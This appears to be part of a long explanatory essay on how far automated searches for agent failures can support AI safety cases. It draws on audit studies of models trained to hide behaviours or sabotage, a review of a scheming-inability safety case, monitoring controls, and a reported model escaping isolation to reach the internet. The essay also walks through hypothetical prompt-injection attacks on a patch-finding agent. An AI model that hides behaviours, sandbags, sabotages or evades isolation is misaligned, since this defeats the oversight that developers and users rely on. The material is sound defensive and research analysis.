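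If the inputs were independent, 63.6 million runs without a crash would give a simpler 3/*n* bound on the crash probability, about 150 times lower than the Good-Turing figure. The discovery probability is more useful for deciding whether to continue, because it shows whether the search is still finding new behaviour. New behaviour is worth examining even when the oracle reports no failure, since the oracle may have missed one.

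With agents, the estimated discovery probability depends heavily on which behaviours the tester counts as the same. If the tester compares the exact text of trajectories, almost every run will be unique and the estimate will be close to 100%. If the tester only records which tools the agent called, the estimate may be close to zero. The patch-finding agent would then get the same label whether it ran a harmless script or a hostile one, so the discovery probability would no longer bound the risk of failure.

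Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* when they repeatedly asked language models to list mathematical theorems. They had to group different names for the same theorem before counting. GPT-4o named 702 theorems, and a smoothed version of the Good-Turing method estimated that it could name 1,189. Sampling was simple because every query used the same prompt and did not depend on earlier answers. Even so, by that estimate, 41% of the theorems GPT-4o could name remained unseen after thousands of answers.

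The formula can also give far too high an estimate if one run shows many new things. In an example from *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025), the hundredth run enters a rarely used part of a program. The number of code elements seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021, so *f*₁/*n* becomes 10.21, which cannot be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such element. Three of the 100 runs do, which gives an estimate of 3%.

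In tests on real programs, this method's median error was about a fifth of the usual estimator's. It would suit agents too, because one unusual trajectory can contain many new pairs of tool calls.

### When the search learns as it goes

Both the 3/*n* bound and the Good-Turing estimate assume that the tester draws every run from the same distribution. A greybox fuzzer or a language-model attacker breaks this assumption by using earlier results to choose the next test.

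Suppose an attacker tries 500 times to make an agent save a stranger's script, and each time the agent ignores the script in one of a few familiar ways. On attempt 501, the agent saves it. The attacker builds on the text that worked, so each later attempt has a 5% chance of making the agent run the script.

If saving the script is the only behaviour seen exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate after attempt 501 is 1/501, or about 0.2%. The chance that the next attempt reveals the more serious behaviour is 25 times higher. If the agent saves the script again on attempt 502, no behaviour has been seen exactly once, so the estimate falls to zero just as the search is getting close to a failure.

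In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme and Liyanage (2021) found that estimators designed for searches that don't learn "systematically and substantially under-estimate the true risk" in greybox fuzzing, a problem they call adaptive bias. An engineer who stops when the estimated risk looks acceptable might have to search orders of magnitude longer to actually reach that level.

Böhme's earlier results were more encouraging. Across six programs, each fuzzed ten times for 100 hours, the estimated total number of paths after 12 to 48 hours came within 10% of the estimate at 100 hours, which was used as the true value. But in one run on the image library, the number of paths seemed to level off at about 2,000, then suddenly rose to about 2,500 after about 65 hours. An estimate made during the plateau would have missed the increase.

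Ecologists have a similar problem when they find a rare species and then search nearby. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) proposes adapting one of their corrections, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which gives less weight to observations that the search was more likely to make. Böhme and Liyanage have since developed estimators for greybox fuzzing. With a language-model attacker, it may be hard to calculate how likely the search was to make each observation.

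A tester can avoid the problem by freezing the attacker and running new, independent tests, much as Mao and colleagues froze AHA's explanations before trying them on new tasks. The usual formulas then apply, but only to that frozen attacker on that set of tasks.

A search can also stop finding new things because it has become repetitive. When Damianakis and Psounis kept rewriting a single strong attack, the search soon stopped finding new techniques. A Good-Turing estimate based on techniques would have been close to zero by the end. That would have been a fair forecast of what that search would find next, but their sweep of the taxonomy showed that other techniques worked.

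### Each new failure costs more

A developer might hope to find the remaining failures by running the search for longer. In a search that does not learn, the expected number of distinct failures found in *n* runs is

Σ [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ],

where *pᵢ* is the chance that a run shows failure *i*. Suppose the rates are 1/1,000, 1/2,000, 1/4,000 and so on. Each doubling of the number of runs then brings about one more failure within reach. If the first takes around 1,000 runs, the eleventh takes around a million.

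In data from almost 300 open-source programs, Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, found that each doubling of computing power added roughly the same number of new vulnerabilities. The computing power needed to find each additional one therefore grew exponentially. Finding the same vulnerabilities again was much easier. With 512 machines, a fuzzer could find in under a minute what one machine found in nearly six hours.

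Böhme and Falk estimated the times for 512 machines by dividing the times in their existing data by the number of machines, without running that many. This assumes that machines can share work without overhead, so real searches would take somewhat longer.

If this pattern holds for an agent, the number of new failures found in the latest doubling of runs roughly predicts how many the next doubling will find. A search that found three new failures between runs 1,500 and 3,000 would find about three more by run 6,000, and another three by run 12,000. But when Böhme and Falk fuzzed one program for three months, discoveries unexpectedly sped up partway through. Their data also come from ordinary software, which costs far less per run than an agent.

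The exponential growth in the number of runs applies to continuing the same search. A developer may find more failures by changing the search, for instance by adding a new place to plant text, than by doubling the number of runs.

### Comparing two searches

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals in one catch and counting how many of them appear in a second. This method, called capture-recapture, also works with two searches for failures.

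Suppose one search finds 40 failures, another finds 30, and 12 appear in both lists. The second search found 12 of the first search's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all failures, the total is

40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

Together the searches found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 distinct failures, which leaves 42 unfound.

This calculation assumes that a failure found by one search is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. In practice, both searches will usually favour the easy failures. Suppose there are really 500 failures, of which 20 are easy and 480 are hard:

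| | Easy failures (20) | Hard failures (480) | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Expected finds, first search | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Expected finds, second search | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| Expected finds in both | 11.2 | 0.8 | 12 |

The searches are independent within each group, and they produce the same totals of 40, 30 and 12, but 442 failures remain unfound instead of 42. The developer can't tell from the two lists alone which case applies.

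Compound failures would tend to fall in the hard group. There may also be failures that neither search can find, such as any that need two planted texts. The estimate leaves these out because they can't appear in either list.

The estimate can be too high if the searches tend to find different failures. One might attack mainly through email and the other through code, which would make the overlap small even if together they had found nearly everything. The overlap also depends on how the developer decides whether two failures are the same. If a stricter rule matched 6 failures instead of 12, the estimated total would double to 200.

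The best pair of searches would therefore work very differently but be able to find the same failures. ChainFuzzer and AgentFuzz would be a poor pair because both trace code to a list of sinks. A language-model attacker and a group of people might be a better pair, though they can also favour the same attacks, as GPT-Red and the human competitors sometimes did.

### Planted failures

A developer can also plant failures and count how many the search finds. Suppose it finds 12 of 20 planted failures, or 60%, along with 30 natural ones. If natural failures are as easy to find as planted ones, there are about 30/0.6 = 50 natural failures, and 20 remain unfound. If they are only half as easy to find, there are about 100, and 70 remain.

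Researchers have mostly planted hidden behaviours in models, rather than compound failures in agents. They train a model to have an undesirable tendency, then ask an auditor to find it. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), an automated investigator succeeded in 13% of its attempts, and in 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many investigations.

Pooling helped less than one might expect, since just four independent investigations would have a 43% chance of including at least one success. Either the investigations tended to fail in the same way, or the correct answer sometimes got lost when the findings were combined.

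*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated auditor on a much larger set of 56 models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests, and was further trained not to admit it. The auditor, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could question the model at length before making ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

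The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of audits using only ordinary conversation and in 58.0% with its best tool, which had another model write varied text openings for the target to continue outside the usual chat format. These rates overstate how well the auditor would do in practice, because a developer who didn't know the answer would have to investigate all ten guesses.

Success rates vary widely between behaviours. The auditor found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits through conversation alone. In one group of models, it found a bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 audits. A behaviour with a 1 in 16 chance of discovery in each audit would take about 47 independent audits to find with 95% probability, whereas seven would be enough at the average success rate.

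Different methods also found different behaviours. When the auditor had access to transcripts from Petri, which simulates conversations and tool results, its overall success rate fell to 30.9%, but it identified a tendency to agree with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17. A developer who kept only the method with the best average would miss some of these discoveries.

Sometimes the auditor had the evidence and still missed the behaviour. One model grew more excitable as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the auditor mistook it for flattery.

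Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, found a similar problem at Anthropic. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, but not to hide it, and mixed them with two benign models. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts per model and a report on each. The reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

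A human auditor who also read some of the most suspicious transcripts correctly identified all five models within two hours. The automated auditor had usually flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but it left this out of its overall reports on the other two saboteurs. The benign models also behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, which made the saboteurs harder to distinguish. Treutlein and colleagues say the automated auditor would have succeeded alone if the saboteurs had been compared with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5.

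Three successes out of three are also weak evidence of a high detection rate. An audit that misses 63% of saboteurs would still catch all three about 5% of the time.

### Do planted failures resemble natural ones?

How researchers plant a behaviour can matter as much as the behaviour itself. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on documents describing the behaviour and others on conversations demonstrating it. They also used two methods to train the models against confessing. Averaged across tools, the auditor's success rate on the same 14 behaviours was 51.3% with the easiest combination of methods and 22.2% with the hardest.

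Natural behaviours could be harder to find than either. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training changes a small and fairly recognisable part of a model, whereas natural problems may develop more diffusely. Somebody also had to think of each planted behaviour, so an auditor may well think of it too. But many natural failures involve no concealment, which could make them easier to find than behaviours that a model has learned to deny.

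Known natural failures, such as the OpenClaw vulnerabilities used to test AgentLens, avoid some of these problems. But somebody has already found them, so they may be easier to find than those still undiscovered.

None of these detection rates applies directly to compound failures. A model that flatters everyone shows its hidden behaviour in ordinary conversation, while a compound failure may appear only when several conditions hold at once. The closest case in AuditBench is a model that gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. The auditor rarely discovered this behaviour through conversation alone. When the auditor used a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

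That behaviour has only one trigger. A developer could measure how well a search finds compound failures by planting some that need two, three or four conditions and reporting a separate detection rate for each number of conditions.

### Random users and attackers

When there is no attacker, as with Summer Yue's deleted email, the average failure rate is a sensible measure. A failure that occurs once in 8,000 runs will affect about 125 in every million uses, and a developer can weigh that number against the harm.

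An attacker can make those conditions occur. Suppose the three conditions are a particular kind of email, a particular kind of calendar entry and a permission left over from an earlier task, each present in 5% of ordinary runs. If an attacker sends the email and the calendar invitation, only the permission still depends on chance. The attack then works once in 20 attempts instead of once in 8,000, and 59 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. If the attacker can also get the agent to loosen the permission, the attack may work every time.

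An attacker also needs only one of the failures that the developer missed. Suppose 42 remain and an attacker's search has an independent 5% chance of finding each one. The chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.95⁴² ≈ 88%.

The effort needed to find new bugs grows exponentially, which gives the developer some protection. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google finds five new critical bugs by fuzzing on 2.5 million machines for a month, and then fixes them. By their estimate, an attacker who ran the same fuzzer on 250 million machines for a month would find at most five more.

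An attacker who searches differently may find failures with much less effort. The developer's runs provide no bound on failures that the developer's search could not produce. Even if the developer completed three million runs with one planted text each and found no failures, the success rate of attacks that plant two texts would still be unknown.

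## What can an automated search support in a safety case?

A developer who cites a search in a safety case has to connect the test results to a claim about the agent in use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this agent does not run programs written by strangers". Evidence is whatever establishes facts, such as test results. An argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim, often by breaking a large claim into smaller ones.

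A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, the evidence for it, or the inference from that evidence to the claim. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind. Unexpected turbulence higher up would defeat the claim itself. A critic could also doubt the evidence if the wind measurements came only from ground level, or the inference if the test used a different drone.

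A single failure found by an automated search is enough to defeat every claim in the safety case that it contradicts. If the search finds no failures, the developer can offer that result as evidence, but its weight depends on how likely the search was to find a failure if one existed.

### Six claims, from weakest to strongest

A search can show that a failure exists with one genuine example, however much else it missed. The developer should keep the trajectory and the exact version of the agent, and have somebody confirm the harm. Confirmation matters because an oracle can be badly wrong. Only 19 of LEST's 312 candidate failures survived review.

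Showing that a known failure is fixed takes more evidence. Suppose an attack worked in 20% of runs before the developer changed the harness. If the change had no effect, 14 runs in a row would be clean only about 4% of the time, so 14 clean runs are fair evidence that the rate has fallen. But an attack that still worked in 1% of runs would also produce 14 clean runs 87% of the time, so this result is poor evidence that the rate is now zero. The fix may also have missed the cause. For example, if the patch-finding agent now blocks only the web address used in the test, it will still run the same script from another address. The developer needs to test variations of the attack, preferably from an attacker that knows about the fix, and to check that the agent can still do its ordinary work.

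A developer may instead want to claim that one agent resists a search better than another. Both agents then need to be tested with the same scenarios, oracle and budget, and the attacker needs an equal chance to adapt to each. The size of the budget can determine which agent appears more resistant. Suppose each attempt against agent A has a 1% chance of success in each of 100 scenarios, while each attempt against agent B has a 50% chance in 20 of those scenarios and no chance in the other 80.

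| Attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken, agent A | Scenarios broken, agent B |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | about 10 | 20 |
| 500 | about 99 | 20 |

Agent A looks better after 10 attempts and far worse after 500, so "more robust" means little without the number of attempts.

A claim that the failure rate in a stated use is below some bound must be based on independent runs sampled from that use, because an automated search concentrates on cases that look dangerous. The 3/*n* rule then gives the bound, which must be adjusted for failures that the oracle misses.

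No number of clean runs brings such a bound down to zero. To claim that no failure of a certain class exists, the developer needs a method that covers every case, such as an attack graph or a proof about the harness's code. Such a method covers only the cases that follow from the facts and rules in its model of the agent, so the developer also has to show that this model matches the running agent. A search can help find mismatches, such as a way of running code that no rule describes.

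The strongest claim a safety case could make is that the agent has no serious compound failure of any kind. Supporting that claim would require a complete account of the harms that count as serious, the conditions that might combine to cause them, and everything an attacker could do.

### Why a clean search cannot establish the strongest claim

Two agents can behave identically in every situation a search tries, even though one is safe everywhere and the other does serious harm when a particular email, calendar entry and permission occur together. If the search never produces that combination, it gives the same clean result for both agents, so the result cannot help anyone tell which one they have.

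A clean result can still lower the probability of a failure if the search had some chance of finding it. Let *q* be the probability, before the search, that the agent has a serious compound failure, and let *d* be the probability that the search would find a failure if there was one. After a clean search, the probability of a failure is

*q*(1 − *d*) / [*q*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *q*].

If *q* is 50% and *d* is 60%, the probability falls to about 29%. Lowering it to 1% would require *d* to be about 99%. For comparison, the auditor in AuditBench found 58.0% of single hidden behaviours with its best tool.

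If the failure requires two planted texts and the search plants only one, *d* is zero and the probability stays at 50%, no matter how long the search runs. Planted failures can be used to estimate *d* only for the kinds of failure that somebody thought to plant, so the search cannot supply *d*, the most important number in the calculation.

### A small safety case for the patch-finding agent

Suppose a company wants the patch-finding agent to fix bugs in its internal projects. The developer might write this safety case:

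- Top claim: over the next three months, version 1 of the agent will run a hostile script from the web in at most 1 in 10,000 bug-fixing tasks.
- First supporting claim: the agent reads a hostile page in at most 1% of tasks. Evidence: reviewers examined 300 past tasks, chosen at random, and found no hostile page.
- Second supporting claim: when the agent reads a hostile page, it runs the script in at most 1% of tasks. Evidence: a language-model attacker practised against the agent. The developer then froze the attacker and had it write a hostile page for each of 300 new tasks, chosen at random. The agent ran none of the scripts.
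- Argument: 0.01 × 0.01 = 1/10,000.

The arithmetic is correct, but the first supporting claim depends on attackers behaving as they did in the past. If an attacker learns about the agent and plants pages where it is likely to search, the agent could meet a hostile page in almost every task. The evidence would then support a bound of only about 1 in 100, which is 100 times weaker than the top claim, even though the agent has not changed. More tests would not help much. The company could restrict the agent to a short list of trusted sites, which would make hostile pages rarer but not impossible.

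The search is also narrow. The attacker wrote one page per task, so it never split an attack between a page and a bug report or relied on a permission left over from earlier work. Training may also have led it to repeat a few techniques. To answer this defeater, the developer could run a second, different kind of search that can combine several entry points. If the searches find most of a set of planted compound failures and no others, the doubt is smaller, though an entry point that nobody listed could still matter.

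A weak oracle is another possible defeater. If it checks only whether the script has created a certain file by the end of the task, it will pass a script that waits until the next day to create it. The developer could keep the test environment running after the task ends, record every process and network connection, and run known hostile scripts to see how many the oracle catches. If it catches only half, the bound in the second supporting claim doubles to 2%, and the top claim weakens to 1 in 5,000.

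The model or the tools may change during the three months. Lee and colleagues note that a supplier may update its model without notice, so the owner of an application cannot always freeze the version that was tested. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models in a game where three agents contributed to a shared target and a rule determined what happened to them if they fell short. Changing only that rule moved the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. Eliminating the agent with the most resources was the safest of five rules for Gemini 3 Pro but the least safe for four of the six other models. The game has little in common with fixing bugs, but it shows that a safety result for one model can reverse for another. The safety case for the patch-finding agent should therefore apply only to an exact model, harness and set of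 tools, and the relevant tests should be repeated after any change.

Finally, the tests may not resemble deployment. A real task might come at the end of a long conversation, with old notes in memory, while each test began afresh. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of an OpenAI model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from those failures. The developer of the patch-finding agent could replay complete past tasks, including their memory and permissions, and then give the agent to a few closely monitored users. Clean results from both would answer this defeater better than another 300 short tests.

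### An external review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind argued in a 2025 safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. The case concerns one model's abilities rather than compound failures, but it also relies on test results to support a claim about deployment.

Let *H* be severe harm, *S* the ability to evade oversight as well as the most skilled people, and *A* sufficient awareness of the model's own situation. The argument has the form

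*H* requires both *S* and *A*.
The model lacks *S* or lacks *A*.
Therefore, the model cannot cause *H*.

The first premise rests on published work and an analysis of possible threats. The second rests on tests of the model's behaviour.

Barrett, Bloomfield, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined this argument from outside the company. Six people each worked on it about a day a week for three months, or around four person-months in total. They first read the case separately to avoid adopting one another's views. Then they checked its scope and logic, made their own list of ways the model could cause harm, and weighed the evidence. They also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the original case fails. To counter the developer's likely bias, they set out to show that the model was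 not safe to deploy.

Much of the reviewers' criticism concerns coverage. The tests of situational awareness covered a narrow range of tasks, and the stealth tests were less independent than their number suggested. The case also did not specify which tools, memory and surrounding software the assured system included, or whether the "internal deployment" it covered meant Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The reviewers had to supply their own definition of severe harm because the case had none.

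They also graded the strength of the evidence by asking how much more likely the test results would be if a claim were true than if it were false. The results moderately supported the claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show the two abilities on Google DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claims that it lacked the abilities that would matter in deployment. Google DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

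The reviewers' broadest objection was to relying on behavioural tests alone. A test shows what a model did on certain tasks, whereas the claim in the safety case is that a dangerous ability is absent. The reviewers argued that tests of a model whose internal workings are unknown cannot justify such a high-stakes decision by themselves. They based this on practice in other safety-critical industries, where companies must also show that their engineering processes and organisation are sound. An automated search for compound failures is also a behavioural test, so the objection applies equally to it.

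The reviewers challenged the first premise, that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, by citing accidents that happened under such oversight. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, although nobody had used stealth. This is a good counterexample. Their other main example, a 2012 software error at the trading firm Knight Capital, is weaker because it cost more than $460 million, which is below the $1 billion threshold in the reviewers' definition of severe harm.

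Google DeepMind had limited contact with the reviewers. It clarified the intended top claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft. The reviewers describe their work as a first response, not a full exchange with the developer. The closest thing to an answer is in the original safety case, where Google DeepMind listed several defeaters but maintained that the case would hold in the near future. The reviewers object that the company neither measured the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

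The review may judge the case by too high a standard. The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research, and they judged it as support for deployment. Many of the gaps would matter less in an exploratory paper. The reviewers also praise the case as unusually explicit about its argument and possible defeaters, and say that its shortcomings reflect the state of the field.

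### How confident can a developer be?

Even a sound argument becomes less certain as the number of uncertain parts grows. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, measured this for part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The part had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each one. If the components are independent, the calculation is

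0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95.

A more cautious method adds up the doubts without assuming independence. Seven doubts of 0.7% come to 4.9%, which gives almost the same answer.

The safety case for the patch-finding agent has two statistical claims, each with 95% confidence. Each claim leaves 5% doubt, and these add up to at most 10%, so confidence in the top claim is at least 90%. To raise this to 95%, the developer would need 97.5% confidence in each supporting claim, which takes about 370 clean tasks instead of 300. Even 99.3% confidence would take only about 490.

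Extra runs do little to reduce the other doubts. If the argument depends on the attacker having been broad enough, and the developer is only 80% confident that it was, confidence in the top claim cannot exceed 80%, whether there were 490 runs or 490,000. Time spent broadening the search or improving its oracle may therefore be much more useful than time spent on further runs.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest ranking defeaters by how much they affect confidence and the argument's logic, how likely they are to be correct, and how much work they would take to resolve. For the patch-finding agent, defeaters about the oracle might come first, because running a few known hostile scripts is quick and could reveal a serious flaw. They also recommend that people outside the company look for defeaters, since developers have blind spots about their own systems.

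These probabilities still depend on judgement. Barrett, Fox and colleagues had several language models estimate them as if they were experts, which makes the process easier to repeat but does not make the estimates correct. They conclude that quantifying confidence is difficult, but trying to do so can improve a safety case. A developer can also gain confidence by claiming less, for example by giving a bound for one use of an agent instead of calling the agent safe.

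### Relying less on the search

A search becomes more useful when the safety case does not depend on it alone. Suppose the harness marks every file that contains text from the web and runs marked files only in a sandbox with no network access, passwords or private data. The developer can then replace the second supporting claim with "no marked file runs outside the sandbox", which is about a limited amount of harness code rather than every decision the model might make.

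The wording of an attack then matters much less, because the barrier applies whatever led the model to run the script. The developer can review every operation that runs code and aim the search at ways around the barrier, such as testing whether a file keeps its mark when the agent copies it or a package installer unpacks it. This narrower search can cover a much larger share of the relevant cases, and any bypass it finds is a definite bug. The safety case would still fail if the developer overlooked a way of running code.

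Limits on permissions can also protect against causes that nobody foresaw. If OpenClaw's mail tool had only been able to move messages to a folder the user could restore them from, Summer Yue could have recovered the email whether compaction, an attacker or a simple mistake had caused the deletion. The developer would have needed to recognise that deleting mail can do harm, which is far easier than predicting the sequence of events that led to the deletion.

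A monitor adds protection when it fails on different attacks from the agent. If 1% of hostile pages fool the agent and a monitor independently stops 90% of those attacks, 0.1% of the pages still succeed. But if the monitor runs on the same model as the agent, the pages that fool the agent may well fool the monitor too, and the success rate could stay close to 1%. The developer should therefore test the agent and monitor together, against an attacker that tries to get past both.

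*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that shows how such controls change a safety case. The trial used an imaginary company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people and wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. Over 12 weeks, a team of four took the roles of safety experts and decision-makers.

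The team first tried to reuse Google DeepMind's safety case, but that case relied on Google's own oversight, which a customer does not get with the model. It also addressed severe harm, which the external reviewers had put at more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. The team therefore shifted most of the argument to controls, including monitoring the code the agent wrote, withdrawing harmful code, and designing robots to withstand any that got through.

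The team listed 18 defeaters, of which 11 concerned the inherited argument that the model is unable to do harm, 4 the controls, and 3 the overall structure. One defeater was that the model might recognise a test and change its behaviour. The team rated this as a severe problem for the inability argument but not applicable to the controls. The controls had other severe problems, which were that the agent might act faster than people could respond and that several controls might fail for the same reason.

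The safety claim covered three months, and any change of model required new validation before the agent could merge code again. The team eventually changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether RobotCorp should invest in developing the controls and gathering evidence. The team had no evidence yet on how well the controls worked, so the trial shows how developers can reshape a safety case but does not show that this one would succeed. Barrett and Bloomfield also worked on the external review, so the trial is not independent support for its conclusions.

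OpenAI has some evidence from actual use. After its long-running model misbehaved, OpenAI added monitoring of whole trajectories and replayed a small set of the situations involved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. This supports a claim that OpenAI had largely addressed known failures. It is weaker evidence about new failures, because OpenAI chose situations where it already knew what could go wrong.

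A later incident shows why several kinds of protection are useful. EconoTimes reports in *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* that a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September 2026. OpenAI's monitors detected the breach after the isolation failed, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

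Controls also have drawbacks. Some patches cannot run without a network, and a monitor that raises too many false alarms will slow everyone down. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case warn that people who oversee AI systems may trust them too readily or tire of alerts. A permission prompt provides almost no protection if the user approves every request without reading it.

### What laboratories require

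Since 2024, twelve AI companies have published frameworks for managing severe risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that new laws increasingly use these frameworks to hold companies to account. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to meet Californian and European rules. It applies to models released to outside users and, in some cases, to internal use where a model might get around oversight. A framework describes how a company intends to manage risk, but a safety case has to argue that a particular system or activity is safe enough.

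OpenAI now applies the idea to training as well as release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

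*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the journalist Bu Shuqing, describes OpenAI's guidelines for safe AI training in more detail. Someone from outside the training team must look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissenting report, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the training run. Auditors need enough access to check the argument, and OpenAI must have a plan to pause affected runs if a new finding, such as a security flaw, invalidates it. The guidelines also call for continuous red teaming of the sandboxes. OpenAI was still putting these practices in place when it published the guidelines.

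*Managing frontier AI risk* reported in November that OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI tests its barriers by having teams of models try to escape or reach the internet. OpenAI also monitors all activity by its frontier research models and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt a job. It does not claim that its isolated environments are impossible to breach. This use of search is sensible because the tests target a specific barrier and the monitors provide a second safeguard if that barrier fails.

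The same month, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and request delays. Outside assessors can correct some of a developer's bias, but if their scope is narrow, they could miss the same failures that a narrow search would.

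### What a search report should disclose

A reader cannot judge a clean result without knowing what the search could have found. Gohar and colleagues propose a standard card for each defeater, based on 16 criteria that they drew from 46 papers. The card records how somebody found the defeater, which version of the system it concerns, where it applies, what risk remains, and when to reconsider it. They have tried the cards in only two case studies, but the same information would be useful in a report on a search. Such a report should include:

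- The exact model, harness, tools, permissions and memory settings, with the date of the tests.
- The harms the search looked for, the places where it could plant text, and the conditions it varied or left fixed.
- How the attacker worked, what examples or training it started with, and what it could see of the target.
- The number of runs and the attempts allowed per scenario, along with the computing cost and the rule for stopping.
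- How the oracle decided what counted as a failure, its known error rates, and how many apparently clean runs people checked.
- Success rates for both runs and scenarios, and the rule for deciding when two failures were the same.
- How many planted failures the search found, with separate figures for failures that need one, two or more conditions.
- Which techniques and combinations the search tried without success, and how many attempts each received.
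- Who ran the search, what access they lacked, and whether the developer could change or withhold their findings.
- The failures that remain unfixed, and the changes to the agent that would require a new search.

A developer may have good reason not to publish working attacks. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case suggest that the developer should then disclose that further evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, let trusted outside reviewers examine it. A report can follow this advice by publishing each attack's mechanism and success rate while restricting access to the attack text.
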